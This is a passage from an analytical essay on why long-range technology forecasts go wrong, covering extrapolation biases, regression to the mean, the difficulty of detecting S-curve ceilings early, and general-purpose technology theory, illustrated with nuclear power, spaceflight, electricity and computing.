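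Forecasters also tend to assume that the things they are not attending to won't change. A Nautilus essay describes an experiment in which people offered more to see their current favourite band in ten years than others would pay now to see their favourite band of ten years ago. The first group apparently expected their tastes to stay the same. The essay also mentions a 1960s film about the office of the future that was roughly right about the machines but showed no women in the office.

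### Extending recent returns

Investors provide evidence from outside the laboratory. In *Expectations of Returns and Expected Returns*, Greenwood and Shleifer (2014) compared six surveys of private investors, investment newsletters, consumers and the finance chiefs of large American companies from 1963 to 2011. Respondents expected high returns from the stock market after it had done well and low returns after it had done badly. NBER's *The Return of Survey Expectations* plots investors' expectations for the coming year alongside returns over the past year, and the two lines almost coincide.

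Investors were most hopeful in January 2000, when their answers to Gallup's survey implied an expected return of about 14 per cent over the next twelve months. They were least hopeful in February 2009, at about 4 per cent. American share prices fell slightly in the year after January 2000 and rose by about half in the year after February 2009. These are extreme cases, but over the whole period returns also tended to be lower when expectations were higher.

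Expertise did not help much, as the finance chiefs' expectations rose and fell with those of ordinary investors (a correlation of 0.77). Respondents also seem to have meant what they said, because money flowed into share funds when expectations were high.

This result is harder to apply to technology than it looks. The surveys mostly asked about the next six or twelve months, and a share price already reflects the good news that buyers know about, which leaves less reason for it to keep rising. Transistor counts and solar panel costs don't have expectations built into them in this way, and Farmer and Lafond's tests suggest that extending an established fall in cost is often sensible. Greenwood and Shleifer note that surveys can be useful for predicting inflation and employment. Their study is strong evidence that people extrapolate, but whether doing so is a mistake depends on the quantity.

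### People underestimate exponential growth

Other research points the opposite way, finding that most people greatly underestimate exponential growth. In 1975 the psychologists Wagenaar and Sagaria showed students an imaginary pollution index with values of 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 for 1970 to 1974, and asked for an intuitive prediction for 1979. The index was growing 2.7-fold every year, so it would have reached about 22,000. In these experiments it was not unusual for two-thirds of the answers to be less than a tenth of the correct figure.

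*Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data* gives a simple formula for the error. If a series really multiplies by e^b each year, people continue it as if it multiplied by

α × e^(βb)

where α is 1 or slightly more and β is typically below 0.2. For the pollution index b is 1. With α at 1 and β at 0.2, people would continue the index at 22 per cent a year and predict about 400 for 1979, which is 55 times too low.

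Other experiments have found much the same thing. Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022) asked 521 people to extend trends in scatterplots. The participants extended straight lines accurately but consistently underestimated exponential growth when the data were noisy. Tversky and Kahneman gave people five seconds to estimate 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1. The correct answer is 40,320, but the median estimate was 2,250, and it fell to 512 when the numbers were in ascending order.

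*Intuition and exponential growth*, a 2021 paper by Schonger and Sele, found that a highly educated group who knew about the bias still misjudged exponential growth. *Misperception of Exponential Growth* reports that people also overestimate their ability to judge such growth. It separates errors of arithmetic from errors of understanding and points out that a calculator can fix only the arithmetic.

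This evidence suggests that anyone who forecast the leading technology by intuition would underestimate its growth. Some forecasters did, as in the mobile phone forecast attributed to McKinsey. Stine and the IAEA's forecasters instead calculated growth from curves and percentages, which avoids the arithmetical error but does not show how long the growth will last. So people can underestimate growth when they judge it by eye, yet overestimate it when they calculate it by assuming that the rate will continue.

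The experiments also used growth much faster than most technologies achieve, so the formula may not hold at 5 or 10 per cent a year. The error also depends on how the figures are presented. *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* found that people did considerably better with falling series than with rising ones. Perhaps a falling cost per watt is easier to project than a rising number of solar panels, though nobody seems to have tested this on forecasters.

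### Agencies and firms that gain from high expectations

The people in these experiments had no reason to want a particular answer, but agencies and companies often do. A high forecast can help an agency get its budget and help a company, such as an AI company today, attract customers and investors.

*Has Futurism Failed?*, Rejeski and Olson's history of the study of the future, describes a certain amount of overselling in the early work of RAND and its offshoots. It also reports that by about 1980 critics were complaining about predictions that fitted the forecasters' policy preferences too conveniently. These complaints were about the field in general, and nobody had measured how much forecasters' interest in the outcome shifted their forecasts.

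Nuclear power offers a rough comparison, because organisations with different interests forecast the same quantity. In Lane's survey of estimates for 2000, the highest came from Westinghouse, which built reactors, and was far too high. The lowest came from a Ford Foundation energy-conservation scenario and was too low. Both errors are in the direction one would expect from those interests, but the forecasters also made different assumptions about how much energy the country would use.

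However, self-interest cannot explain why the forecasts changed. The Atomic Energy Commission promoted nuclear power throughout the 1960s, yet forecasts of American capacity in 1980 went from too low in 1962 to almost three times the actual figure in 1967. The rush of reactor orders between those years is a better explanation. Westinghouse and General Electric also lost money on their fixed-price reactors, which suggests that they largely believed their own forecasts, although they may have accepted some losses to win the market.

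### Schnaars and the mood of the 1960s

Steven Schnaars, a marketing professor, argued in *Megamistakes* (1989) that business forecasters were swayed by the mood of their time. He examined dozens of old forecasts by companies, business magazines and researchers, and only about 20 per cent had proved accurate, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Flawed Forecasts*.

According to Management Today's *Back to the future again* (1989), his chapter on the 1960s argues that experts were almost unanimous and found it nearly impossible to think outside their own period. The Apollo programme had made it seem that engineers could do anything. Ford, General Motors and Chrysler spent millions of dollars on jet-powered cars, while Gulf Oil, Standard Oil and Nestlé made biscuits, soups and cereals from oil. In 1972, Goodyear's moving pavements were expected to become a $6 billion business in the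 1980s.

Alvin Toffler's bestseller *Future Shock* (1970) has the same outlook. It cites the growing speed of travel, from 100 mph trains in the 1880s to spacecraft at 18,000 mph, as one sign that change was accelerating. By the time the book came out, Apollo 10 had set the crewed speed record that still stands.

If Schnaars is right, asking more experts would not have helped, because they would all have made the same mistake. But near-unanimity is weak evidence of a shared mood, because experts also agree when they have all read the same budgets and timetables, as RAND's space panel had.

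A better test would compare forecasts from the 1960s with the same kinds of forecast from calmer decades, using the same standard of success. Some of the enthusiasms of the 1960s predate the Apollo program. Scientists were already talking about extracting edible fats from petroleum in 1926.

Several of the failed forecasts were also just early. Management Today objected in 1989 that many of the ideas Schnaars dismissed looked possible again, including shopping from home on a screen and computer-guided cars. The Christian Science Monitor mocked the idea of lawn-mowing robots and listed picture telephones among the things that had never arrived. Both are now ordinary products. A scorer today would probably give the forecasters more than 20 per cent, but the products still came too late for a company that had built a factory in 1970.

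Schnaars advised against falling in love with the technology and recommended asking who would buy it, what it offered them beyond what they already had, and whether that was worth the price. Those questions would have been useful to ask about the family helicopter, whatever caused the enthusiasm for it.

### The fastest of ten technologies

Forecasters could overrate the leading technology even if they had no bias. Suppose ten technologies are improving at true rates that average 5 per cent a year, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 3 percentage points. A forecaster estimates each rate from a few years of data. Measurement errors and lucky or unlucky years add noise to the estimates, also with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points.

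The estimates will be more spread out than the true rates, with a standard deviation of √(3² + 3²), or about 4.24 points. The highest of ten values drawn at random from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the apparent leader's estimated rate will average 5 + 1.54 × 4.24, or about 11.5 per cent a year.

The leading technology probably leads partly because it improves quickly and partly because of luck. In this example, true differences and noise contribute equally to the variation in measured rates, so on average only half of its 6.5-point lead is real, and its expected true rate is about 8.3 per cent. Over thirty years, growth of 11.5 per cent a year multiplies performance by 26, while 8.3 per cent multiplies it by 11, so a forecaster who extends the apparent rate overstates final performance by a factor of about 2.4.

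The error depends heavily on the amount of noise.

| Noise (standard deviation) | Leader's apparent rate | Leader's expected true rate | Overstatement after 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 9.9% | 9.4% | 1.1 times |
| 3 points | 11.5% | 8.3% | 2.4 times |
| 6 points | 15.3% | 7.1% | 9.3 times |

The overstatement also grows with the number of technologies. With 3 points of noise, picking the leader out of a hundred raises it to about 4.1 times.

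Statisticians call this effect regression to the mean. It works in both directions, so technologies that seem to be doing badly will on average do better than they appear to. Forecasts of nuclear power made around 2000, after years of stagnation, fit this pattern because they were too low. Farmer and Lafond found that the fastest-improving technologies also vary most from year to year, which suggests that the leader's rate may be even less reliable than in this simple example.

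But noise alone cannot explain the biggest failures. World nuclear capacity grew very fast in the decade before 1975, and the figures were accurate. A forecaster in 1974 had no way to know how much of that growth, if any, was due to luck.

Errors in measuring a trend can also be biased. In 2001 Ray Kurzweil wrote that the human lifespan was growing by almost half a year every year, and he expected the annual gain to exceed a full year within a decade. Life expectancy was rising by about 0.3 years annually worldwide and 0.2 in the United States. An enthusiast who rounds up the current rate will overstate growth by more than the table suggests.

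### O'Neill's attempted correction

If people overrate whatever technology has recently surged, a forecaster could give it less weight and look for technologies that others have neglected. Gerard O'Neill, a Princeton physicist, tried something like this in *2081*, his 1981 book of forecasts for the next hundred years. He studied where earlier forecasters such as Jules Verne, Rudyard Kipling and H. G. Wells had gone wrong, and tried to do the opposite.

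O'Neill concluded that most of the earlier forecasters had expected too much social and political change and too little technological change. He also thought they had been slow to see how quickly spaceflight would develop, so he expected a great deal of it. He forecast satellites beaming energy to earth by 2000 and interstellar probes by 2025. He expected many space colonies by about 2010, with more being built each year. He also predicted that reusable spacecraft of 1990s design, in a fleet much smaller than the world's airliner fleet, could carry several hundred million people a year into space and back.

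None of this has happened, and fewer than a thousand people have ever been to space. Most of O'Neill's forecasts are for 2081, so only a few can be scored yet, and those are about as wrong as Stine's.

Spaceflight was arguably a neglected technology by 1981, since nobody had been to the moon for nine years, but regression to the mean only justifies moving a forecast part of the way towards the average. In the example with ten technologies, one that appears to be improving by 1 per cent a year has an expected true rate of 3 per cent, which is still below average. Regression to the mean therefore gives no reason to expect a neglected technology to become the leader. O'Neill had also been campaigning for space colonies since the 1970s, so he was not a neutral judge of what other people had underrated. His case is poor evidence against discounting recent surges, though it shows that reversing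 other people's mistakes is not enough to make a good forecast.

### Direct evidence and inference

There is good direct evidence that people judge by how easily examples come to mind, overrate what they are attending to, and underestimate exponential growth when they guess. There is also good evidence that investors extrapolate from recent returns. It is only an inference that any of these habits shaped technology forecasts made decades ahead. That inference is weakest for the investors' habit, because extrapolating a trend is often a sensible way to forecast technology.

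The statistical effect is more certain, because it follows from arithmetic whenever someone picks the fastest of several noisy trends and extends it in full. However, there is no estimate of how noisy the trends that forecasters used were. The social explanations depend on historical examples with several causes present at once. In 1967 a forecaster of nuclear power was surrounded by promoters, excited press coverage and a real rush of orders, and nobody can now tell how much each of them mattered.

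An experiment could separate some of these causes. Researchers could show people the same thirty years of data, tell half of them it describes a famous technology and the rest that it describes an obscure one, and ask everyone to extend it for another thirty years. If prominence alone raises forecasts, the people told it was a famous technology should give higher ones.

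## Whether a plateau can be seen in advance

Someone who felt no special enthusiasm for the leading technology would still have to judge when its growth will level off. Often the only evidence is the growth so far. The most common S-curve, the logistic, has the formula

y = K ÷ (1 + e^(−r(t − t0)))

where y is the quantity at time t, K is the ceiling, r is the growth rate at the start and t0 is the midpoint, when y reaches half of K. Long before the midpoint, the term with the exponent is much larger than 1. The 1 then hardly matters, and the formula is very nearly

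y = K e^(−r t0) × e^(rt)

Well before its midpoint, a logistic curve with ceiling K, growth rate r and midpoint t0 is almost the same as exponential growth from a starting level of K e^(−r t0). Forecasters can estimate the starting level and the growth rate from early figures, but they cannot separate K from t0, because countless pairs of the two give the same starting level. Making the ceiling ten times as high and the midpoint 2.3 ÷ r years later leaves the early figures almost unchanged. With r at 0.3, that delay is a little under eight years.

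### Two ceilings with the same beginning

The table shows this for ceilings of 1,000 and 10,000, with r at 0.3, next to growth that never slows.

| Year | Ceiling 1,000 | Ceiling 10,000 | No ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 4.46 | 4.48 | 4.48 |
| 10 | 19.7 | 20.0 | 20.1 |
| 15 | 82.6 | 89.2 | 90.0 |
| 20 | 287 | 388 | 403 |
| 30 | 890 | 4,476 | 8,103 |
| 40 | 994 | 9,421 | 162,755 |

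After ten years and a 20-fold increase, the two S-curves differ by less than 2 per cent. A logistic curve at 8 per cent of its ceiling is 8 per cent below the exponential it started on, and the two percentages stay equal as it grows. If the figures are only accurate to within 10 per cent, forecasters can't expect to notice the ceiling until growth has reached at least a tenth of it. In practice it will take longer, because they have to estimate the exponential from the same figures.

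Three perfect measurements would be enough to find the ceiling of a logistic curve, but real growth may follow some other curve. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) constructs S-curves that grow at a constant rate until they reach exactly half their ceiling. Even unlimited perfect measurements taken before that point would contain no information about the ceiling.

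They also simulated an epidemic in a population with one small group and one large one. Two quite different sets of assumptions about immunity and incubation gave the same number of cases for 18 days, then the totals diverged sharply. The same could happen with new technologies. The first buyers are often enthusiasts, and if later buyers want different things, forecasters can't learn anything about them from early sales.

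Even a clear slowdown doesn't prove that there is a ceiling. *Parameter uncertainty in dynamical models*, a 2026 paper on epidemics, includes a growth model in which y increases each year by r × y^p. If p is 0.9, r is 0.3 and y starts at 1, the growth rate falls from 30 per cent a year to 19 per cent by year 20 and 14 per cent by year 40, but y keeps growing without limit.

### How much of the curve a forecaster needs

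Debecker and Modis fitted about 35,000 curves to simulated data to test how far forecasters can trust a fitted ceiling (*Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*, 1994). Their rule of thumb is that if the data cover at least half of the S-curve and each point is accurate to within 10 per cent, the fitted ceiling will be within 20 per cent of the true one, with 90 per cent confidence.

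That is quite accurate, but it comes late for anyone who wants to know whether a young technology will keep growing. The rule is hard to apply, too, because a forecaster can't be sure he has seen half the curve unless he already knows the ceiling. *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021) found an extremely wide range of plausible ceilings when the data covered only the early and middle parts of a logistic curve.

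The errors also tend to be underestimates. *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of forecasting methods, reports that fitting programs flatten the curve as early and as low as the data allow, and advises forecasters to try several fits and prefer the one with the highest ceiling. Sandberg and colleagues find that early fits tend to put the ceiling at about twice the present level and the turning point close to the present date. They suggest treating such a ceiling as a minimum unless there is reason to expect growth to slow very abruptly.

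In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that American oil output would peak in about 1970 and world output between 1985 and 2000. American output did peak in 1970, but world output kept rising, and later forecasters kept announcing that the peak was near. Epidemic forecasters have made similar mistakes. A paper published in July 2020 predicted a total of 14.12 million COVID-19 infections worldwide, and by September 2021 there had been at least ten times as many.

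### Wagenvoort's simulated S-curves

In his 2026 Oxford thesis, Wagenvoort measured this bias by simulating logistic growth with a known ceiling and modest noise. He fitted curves to 50 yearly figures that ended at various stages of the rise, and ran 10,000 simulations for each stage.

When the simulated data ended at 5 per cent of the true ceiling, the median fitted ceiling was only 0.4 times the true one, and half of the fits fell between 0.2 and 0.55 times. The fitting method was designed for exactly the kind of noise in the simulation. Non-linear least squares, a more common method, gave a better median of 0.7, but the middle half of its estimates ran from 0.2 to 20 times the true ceiling. With both methods, the bias lasted until the data covered 30 to 40 per cent of the rise. More data from the same early stage reduced the scatter but did not solve the problem.

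The better-behaved method got the growth rate about right but typically put the midpoint seven years ahead when it was really ten. With very noisy data and only 20 observations, however, the fitted ceilings tended to be too high rather than too low.

Wagenvoort connects this with Amara's law, the saying that people overestimate a technology's effects in the short run and underestimate them in the long run. Fitted S-curves could partly explain the long-run underestimates, since they flatten too soon. But they can't explain long-range forecasts that were far too high, such as the nuclear forecasts of 1974.

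He also devised a correction. It simulates many curves with the growth rate and noise from the original fit, measures how far the fitted ceilings fall short, and raises the original estimate by the same proportion. In simulations that ended at 5 per cent of the ceiling, this brought the median estimate close to the true ceiling, and half of the estimates fell between about 0.6 and 1.25 times the true value.

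The corrected curve for solar power reaches about 9,000 GW of capacity in 2030, nearly five times the 2024 level. But the solar figures are about five times as noisy as the data in his main simulations, and he offers the forecast to illustrate the method.

### Forecasts based on 120 finished curves

A forecaster who can't find a technology's ceiling in its own record might learn something from older technologies. Wagenvoort and three colleagues collected 1,362 historical series and kept 120, from canals to mobile phones, that had reached at least 80 per cent of their estimated ceilings.

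When they adjusted for each technology's own ceiling, growth rate and date, the curves looked very similar. The shape that worked best slows down earlier than the logistic:

- Logistic: growth rate = r × (1 − y/K)
- Wagenvoort's preferred curve: growth rate = r × (1 − (y/K)^(2/3))

At 5 per cent of the ceiling, growth has slowed by 5 per cent on the logistic curve and by nearly 14 per cent on the other curve. A forecaster who could rely on the other curve would therefore have a stronger early sign of the ceiling. That curve accounts for 93 per cent of the variation among the 120 series, but only after the researchers have used each series' full record to estimate its ceiling and growth rate.

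Each forecast starts with a broad range of possible ceilings and growth rates, informed by the historical record, and narrows it using the technology's own data. This gives a range of possible futures with probabilities attached. In tests that hid the later part of each series, 68 technologies had enough data to forecast from 5 per cent of the ceiling. The central forecasts for these were typically within a factor of two, even decades ahead, which is impressive because the technologies still had to grow 20-fold to reach their ceilings.

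The test probably makes the method look somewhat better than it is. The researchers used the full histories to choose the shape of the curve and to decide how much to widen the original ranges, which were too narrow. The historical record also overrepresents successes, because people seldom keep decades of statistics about a machine that sold 25 units and disappeared.

Their results for solar and wind power show how much a visible slowdown helps in estimating the ceiling. Wind power's growth has begun to slow, and they estimate with 90 per cent probability that it has reached between 12 and 63 per cent of its ceiling. Solar power is still growing almost exponentially, so its range is much wider in relative terms, from 0.3 to 14 per cent. For solar output in 2050, the thesis gives a 90 per cent range of 13,000 to 470,000 terawatt-hours (TWh). The top of that range is about six times all the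 useful energy people consume today, which is a reason to doubt it, independent of the growth curve.

A ceiling can also move. Gas and hydropower had nearly stopped gaining share of the world's energy, but their output kept growing with total demand. In a 30-year test, both rose above the method's forecast range. Letting the ceiling rise by 2 per cent a year, roughly the growth rate of world energy use, greatly improved the forecasts.

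### Nuclear power as seen from 1974

Wagenvoort chose nuclear power as another deliberately difficult test. Using data up to 1974, his method gives a median forecast of about 11,000 TWh of useful energy in 2024, more than four times the actual figure of about 2,500 TWh. The actual figure was within the 95 per cent range, but close to the bottom. From 1984 the method does reasonably well, because growth had visibly slowed by then.

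The IAEA's most likely forecast for 2000, made in 1974, was ten times too high. Wagenvoort's median for 2000 would have been lower than his median for 2024, and actual nuclear output was similar in both years, so his method would have been at most about five times too high for 2000. It would probably have been more accurate than the IAEA's forecast without using any information about reactors, though it benefited from a curve chosen with hindsight.

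He attributes the slowdown to the accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011, and points out that forecasters can't predict such events from a smooth curve. Yet American utilities had stopped ordering reactors before the first of these accidents, so a forecaster who counted orders as well as output could have foreseen much of the American slowdown.

### What early figures leave undecided

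Early figures alone do not show whether a young trend will continue for decades or is an S-curve about to flatten. An exponential may fit them very well, but it would also fit the beginning of a logistic curve. Fitting an S-curve does not settle the question either, because the usual methods tend to find a ceiling close to the present level even when the true one is much higher.

Sceptics are almost certainly right that a technology's growth will end some day. But this is true whether the technology will double once more or grow a thousandfold, so it helps little in choosing between long-range forecasts.

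The disagreement matters much less over short periods. If a logistic curve with r at 0.3 per year has just reached its midpoint, extending its current percentage growth rate gives a forecast that is about 10 per cent too high after three years and 2.4 times the actual value after ten. A good record over two or three years is therefore weak evidence that a forecaster has judged the ceiling correctly.

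### Limits that help and limits that mislead

Forecasters can predict a plateau better if they know something that is not in the growth figures. Sandberg and colleagues tested this in 500 trials, each time estimating the ceiling of a logistic curve from five noisy measurements of its first half. Their estimates averaged 0.88 times the true ceiling when they also had to estimate the growth rate, and 1.04 times when they knew it. But they ruled out in advance any ceiling above twice the true one, so the test was easier than a real forecast.

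Knowing a technology's ceiling helps in predicting when it will reach a given level. Wagenvoort took each technology's ceiling from its full history and used only its early figures to make the predictions. With figures up to 10 per cent of the ceiling, the median prediction was about one year late for reaching a quarter of the ceiling and six years late for 90 per cent. With figures up to only 2.5 per cent, the errors grew to about five and twelve years. A physical limit could therefore be very useful, if growth really will stop there.

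Growth can stop well below many known limits. Nuclear power stopped gaining share when it produced about one-sixth of the world's electricity, far short of the 100 per cent maximum. Engineers can also get round some limits, as they did with the one Platt expected the speed of light to place on computers.

In *The Industry-Technology Life Cycle*, Ayres (1987) describes progress as a series of barriers and breakthroughs. He argues that experts can often identify the barriers, because they come from the laws of nature and the properties of materials, but that the date of a breakthrough is very hard to predict. In the seventeenth century, for example, scientists knew that accurate navigation required a clock that would keep time on a moving ship. A spring-driven clock could do this, but good spring steel was hard to make until Benjamin Huntsman developed a new process in the 1740s. Ayres also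 expects research to yield less as a technology approaches its next barrier. If so, a rise in the research cost of each improvement might be a warning before progress slows.

### Inputs that cannot keep growing

A limit on what a trend consumes is sometimes easier to find than a limit on the trend itself. Suppose a programme costs 0.1 per cent of a country's income, and its budget grows by 30 per cent a year while the economy grows by 3 per cent. In about 17 years it will cost 5 per cent of national income. Even if the government is willing to spend 10 per cent, the budget can keep growing at that rate for only about three more years. A forecaster can therefore estimate when spending must slow without knowing exactly how much the government will tolerate. Progress may continue after that, but only if people get more from each unit of money.

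This argument fails if people find a substitute for the scarce input. In 2006 Ayres applied it to the American economy. He argued that past drivers of growth, including specialisation, saving, cheap natural resources and more efficient use of fuel, were running out or had slowed. He concluded that American growth was almost certainly slowing and "could soon cease altogether".

A deep recession did begin at the end of 2007, and growth since then has been slower than in the late twentieth century. But the economy kept growing, and by 2024 it was about 40 per cent larger than in 2006. Ayres had also been sceptical about unconventional oil because of the huge investment it required. American companies made that investment, and in 2018 oil output passed the 1970 peak that Hubbert had predicted.

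Ayres also suggested looking for extrapolations that contradict each other. If world nuclear capacity had kept growing after 1975 as fast as in the previous ten years, it would have passed 40,000 GW by 2000. But the IAEA's 1974 forecast implied only about 9,000 GW for all the world's power stations, including nuclear ones, so at least one of these figures had to be wrong. The contradiction did not show which trend would break, or when, and both figures proved much too high.

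## General-purpose technology as a test of such forecasts

Early growth figures rarely show how far a technology will go, so a forecaster might instead ask what kind of technology it is. Economists call a technology general-purpose if people use it across most of the economy, it keeps improving, and it prompts further inventions in the industries that use it. The usual examples are steam power, electricity and computing. In *A New Industrial Revolution?*, published in the IMF's magazine, Kishtainy (2025) argues that AI may be another.

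A way of recognising general-purpose technologies early would be valuable, because takeover forecasts are much more believable for them than for other inventions. With such a method, a forecaster in 1974 might have expected more from computers than from reactors.

### Three criteria and a feedback loop

Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg published the standard theory in 1995. The economist Vernon Ruttan summarises their criteria in *General Purpose Technology, Revolutionary Technology, and Technological Maturity* (2008):

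- Many uses: the technology affects productivity in a large number of industries.
- Improvement: it keeps getting better, and costs in its own industry keep falling.
- Knock-on invention: it leads the industries that use it to develop new products and processes.

Improvements in a general-purpose technology encourage inventions that use it, and those inventions encourage further improvements. When chips get better, a carmaker gains more from research into electronic engine controls. When carmakers and other firms design products around chips, they buy more of them, which makes further improvements to chips more profitable.

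But nobody collects the whole benefit, which slows the loop. Suppose a chip maker could improve its chips for $100 million, and ten industries would each gain $20 million from the better chips if they spent $8 million redesigning their products. The total gain would be $200 million and the total cost $180 million, so the improvement is worth making. But if the chip maker can charge for only 40 per cent of the gain, it would earn $80 million and lose $20 million, so it doesn't go ahead. The ten industries also depend on each other. If only five redesign their products, the total gain is $100 million, which is less than the total cost of $140 million.

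Bresnahan and Trajtenberg concluded that ordinary markets tend to produce too little of this kind of innovation, and too late. A forecaster who has correctly identified a general-purpose technology should therefore expect delays. The theory also doesn't provide a growth curve to extrapolate. In a later model by Kenneth Carlaw and Richard Lipsey, which Ruttan describes, growth never settles to a steady rate.

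### Forty years from power stations to productivity

The best-known example of such a delay comes from *The Dynamo and the Computer*, by the economic historian Paul David (1990). Edison opened his first central power stations in 1882. By 1899 only 3 per cent of American homes had electric light, and electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the power that drove factory machinery. Both shares took about two more decades to reach half.

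One reason was that early motors saved factory owners little money. Most factories already had steam engines, and *How They Won the Market* (Wengenroth, 1993) reports that electricity could hardly compete with steam on energy costs. A steam engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried power from the shafts to the machines. At first, many owners used electric motors to turn sections of the same shafts. The change from these shafts to motors that drove individual machines took from about 1880 to 1930, as *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes.

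The larger savings came when each machine had its own motor. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, explain that a factory could then have a single storey, with machines standing in the order in which materials passed through them. The building could be lighter because it no longer had to hold up shafts, and workers could alter one department without stopping the others. But few owners would demolish a usable factory for these advantages, so the gains mostly had to wait until new factories were built. Power from central stations also did not become much cheaper until after about 1914.

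The effect on productivity was then very large. For about three decades, American manufacturers' output had grown by less than 1 per cent a year relative to the labour and capital they used, but from 1919 to 1929 it grew by more than 5 per cent a year. Productivity growth accelerated in 13 of the 14 main industry groups, as one would expect if they were all benefiting from the same technology.

David and Wright attribute only part of the rise in American manufacturing productivity growth to electricity. Mass immigration from Europe ended, and industrial wages after 1920 were 50 to 70 per cent higher, relative to other prices, than ten years earlier. This gave employers a strong reason to organise work better. In Britain, manufacturing productivity growth rose much less, from 0.6 per cent a year before 1914 to 1.9 per cent in 1924–37, even though British factories used electricity about as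 widely as American ones by the end of the 1930s.

Other research is less favourable to the theory. Ristuccia and Solomou (2014), in *Can general purpose technology theory explain economic growth?*, compared the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Japan and found no general productivity boost from the spread of electric power. The gains varied widely between countries. Jovanovic and Rousseau (2005), in *General purpose technologies*, found that American productivity growth tended to be lower during the electrical era (1894 to 1930, by their dating) and the computer era (since 1971) than at other times.

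David's account of delay fits the slow growth during those eras, but it also makes the theory hard to disprove. Someone who believes in a new technology can treat slow productivity growth as a sign that firms are still adapting, and fast growth as a sign that they have finished. A forecast is testable only if it gives a date by which the gains should appear.

Computers prompted David to write about electricity. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and David (1989) replied that people could have said the same of dynamos in 1900. American productivity growth did pick up in the mid-1990s, but the faster growth lasted only about ten years. David and Wright had warned in 1999 that no one could tell from the history of electricity whether such a surge would come or what it would look like.

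### Applying the criteria when the forecasts were made

The criteria are useful in forecasting only if people can apply them before the outcome is known. A sensible rule is to count only uses that already have paying customers. Without it, atomic power in the late 1940s would have looked like the most general technology in history, because Newsweek's list of its possible uses ran from power stations to heated clothing.

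The table applies the criteria to what forecasters could have known at the time. The marks are rough, and anyone filling in such a table now already knows the outcomes.

| Technology and date | Many uses | Improvement | Knock-on invention | How forecasts turned out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity, 1900 | Yes: light, telephones, trams, metal refining | Yes | Yes: aluminium smelting, electric railways | Good on communication, mixed on power |
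| Aircraft, 1945 | Partly: war, mail, passengers, crop-dusting | Yes | Some, such as aerial surveying | Too high for family aeroplanes |
| Nuclear power, 1974 | No: electricity and naval ships | Bigger reactors, but rising construction costs | Very little | About ten times too high for 2000 |
| Human spaceflight, 1969 | No: exploration and prestige | Performance yes, cost no | Very little | Far too high |
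| Satellites, 1969 | Partly: communication, weather, spying | Yes | Yes, in broadcasting and weather forecasting | Good |
| Computing, 1967 | Yes: payrolls, banking, science, air defence | Yes, with steadily falling costs | Yes: airline booking systems, computer-controlled machine tools | Mostly good |

Electricity and computing clearly meet all three criteria, and forecasters did fairly well on both. Nuclear power does badly on the criteria because, even where it succeeded, it gave its users little to invent. Reactors became France's main source of electricity, but a French factory could not do anything with that electricity that it couldn't have done with electricity from coal.

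The criteria are more useful for judging how widely a technology will affect the economy than how fast it will grow. Solar panels have only one main product, electricity, so they would score as badly as reactors on spurring other inventions, yet people who extrapolated their falling costs were right. Electricity met all the criteria in 1900, but Tesla was wrong about sending power without wires.

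A young technology can also fail the test and pass it later. Ruttan (2006) recounts in *Is War Necessary for Economic Growth?* that the American army paid for the first all-purpose electronic computer, completed in 1946, and that the first program run on it simulated the ignition of a hydrogen bomb. Computers had hardly any paying customers outside the armed forces that year. Even in 1960, defence accounted for almost 80 per cent of semiconductor sales, and Moore made his forecast only five years later. Passing the test is therefore more informative than failing it, at least in a technology's first decade or two.

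### Measuring generality with patents

A numerical measure would leave less room for judgement. Researchers have tried to get one from patents, which cite the earlier inventions they build on. If a patent's citations come from many different fields, the invention was probably useful in many fields. A common measure is

generality = 1 − (s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …)

where each s is the share of the citations that comes from one field. If they all come from the same field, the score is 0. If they are divided equally among five fields, it is 1 − 5 × 0.2², or 0.8.

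Hall and Trajtenberg, in *Uncovering GPTs with Patent Data*, applied measures of this kind to three million American patents granted between 1967 and 1999. The patents with extreme scores on several measures mostly concerned information and communication technology, especially internet transactions and a way of organising software. This is encouraging, but they used citations up to 2002, when the importance of computers was already obvious. Patents collect citations over many years, so the measures are least reliable for new patents, which are the ones a forecaster would need to assess.

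Studies of electricity, the usual example of a general-purpose technology, have given contradictory results. Moser and Nicholas (2004), in *Was electricity a general purpose technology?*, examined patents that publicly traded companies obtained in the 1920s. According to Petralia (2018), they rejected the hypothesis that electricity was a general-purpose technology. Petralia also cites Feldman and Yoon, who found the characteristics of a general-purpose technology in the Cohen–Boyer method of recombining genes.

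Either electricity was less general than historians think, or patents are a poor way to measure generality. There is a good case for the second explanation, because electricity had been sold commercially for forty years by the 1920s, and factory owners did not need a patent to rearrange their machines. *In Defense of Electricity as a General Purpose Technology* (2007) looks at energy productivity in Swedish industry instead and finds a clear benefit in the broad branches that used electricity for several purposes. However, *Unravelling the Trail of a GPT* (2017) uses patents from 1860 to 1930 and concludes that electricity does meet the criteria. Researchers with complete records still disagree about electricity a century later, so a forecaster in 1900 could not have settled the question with a few years of patents.

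The economic historian Alexander Field has objected that the label "general-purpose technology" is loose and that people apply it in hindsight. The lists of such technologies give his objection some support. One by Lipsey and colleagues includes waterwheels, railways, lasers and the internet, along with ways of organising work such as the factory system, and Nathan Rosenberg proposed adding chemical engineering. David and Wright worried that history might not be long enough to contain so many separate revolutions, and suggested that some entries might be parts of others.

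### Ruttan's six technologies

Ruttan's list is a particularly difficult case for using the label "general-purpose technology" as a test. In 2006 he discussed six such technologies: aircraft, nuclear power, computers, semiconductors, the internet and space technology. He mainly argued that American military spending had played an important part in developing all of them. He also wrote that they had affected product development and productivity across a broad range of industries.

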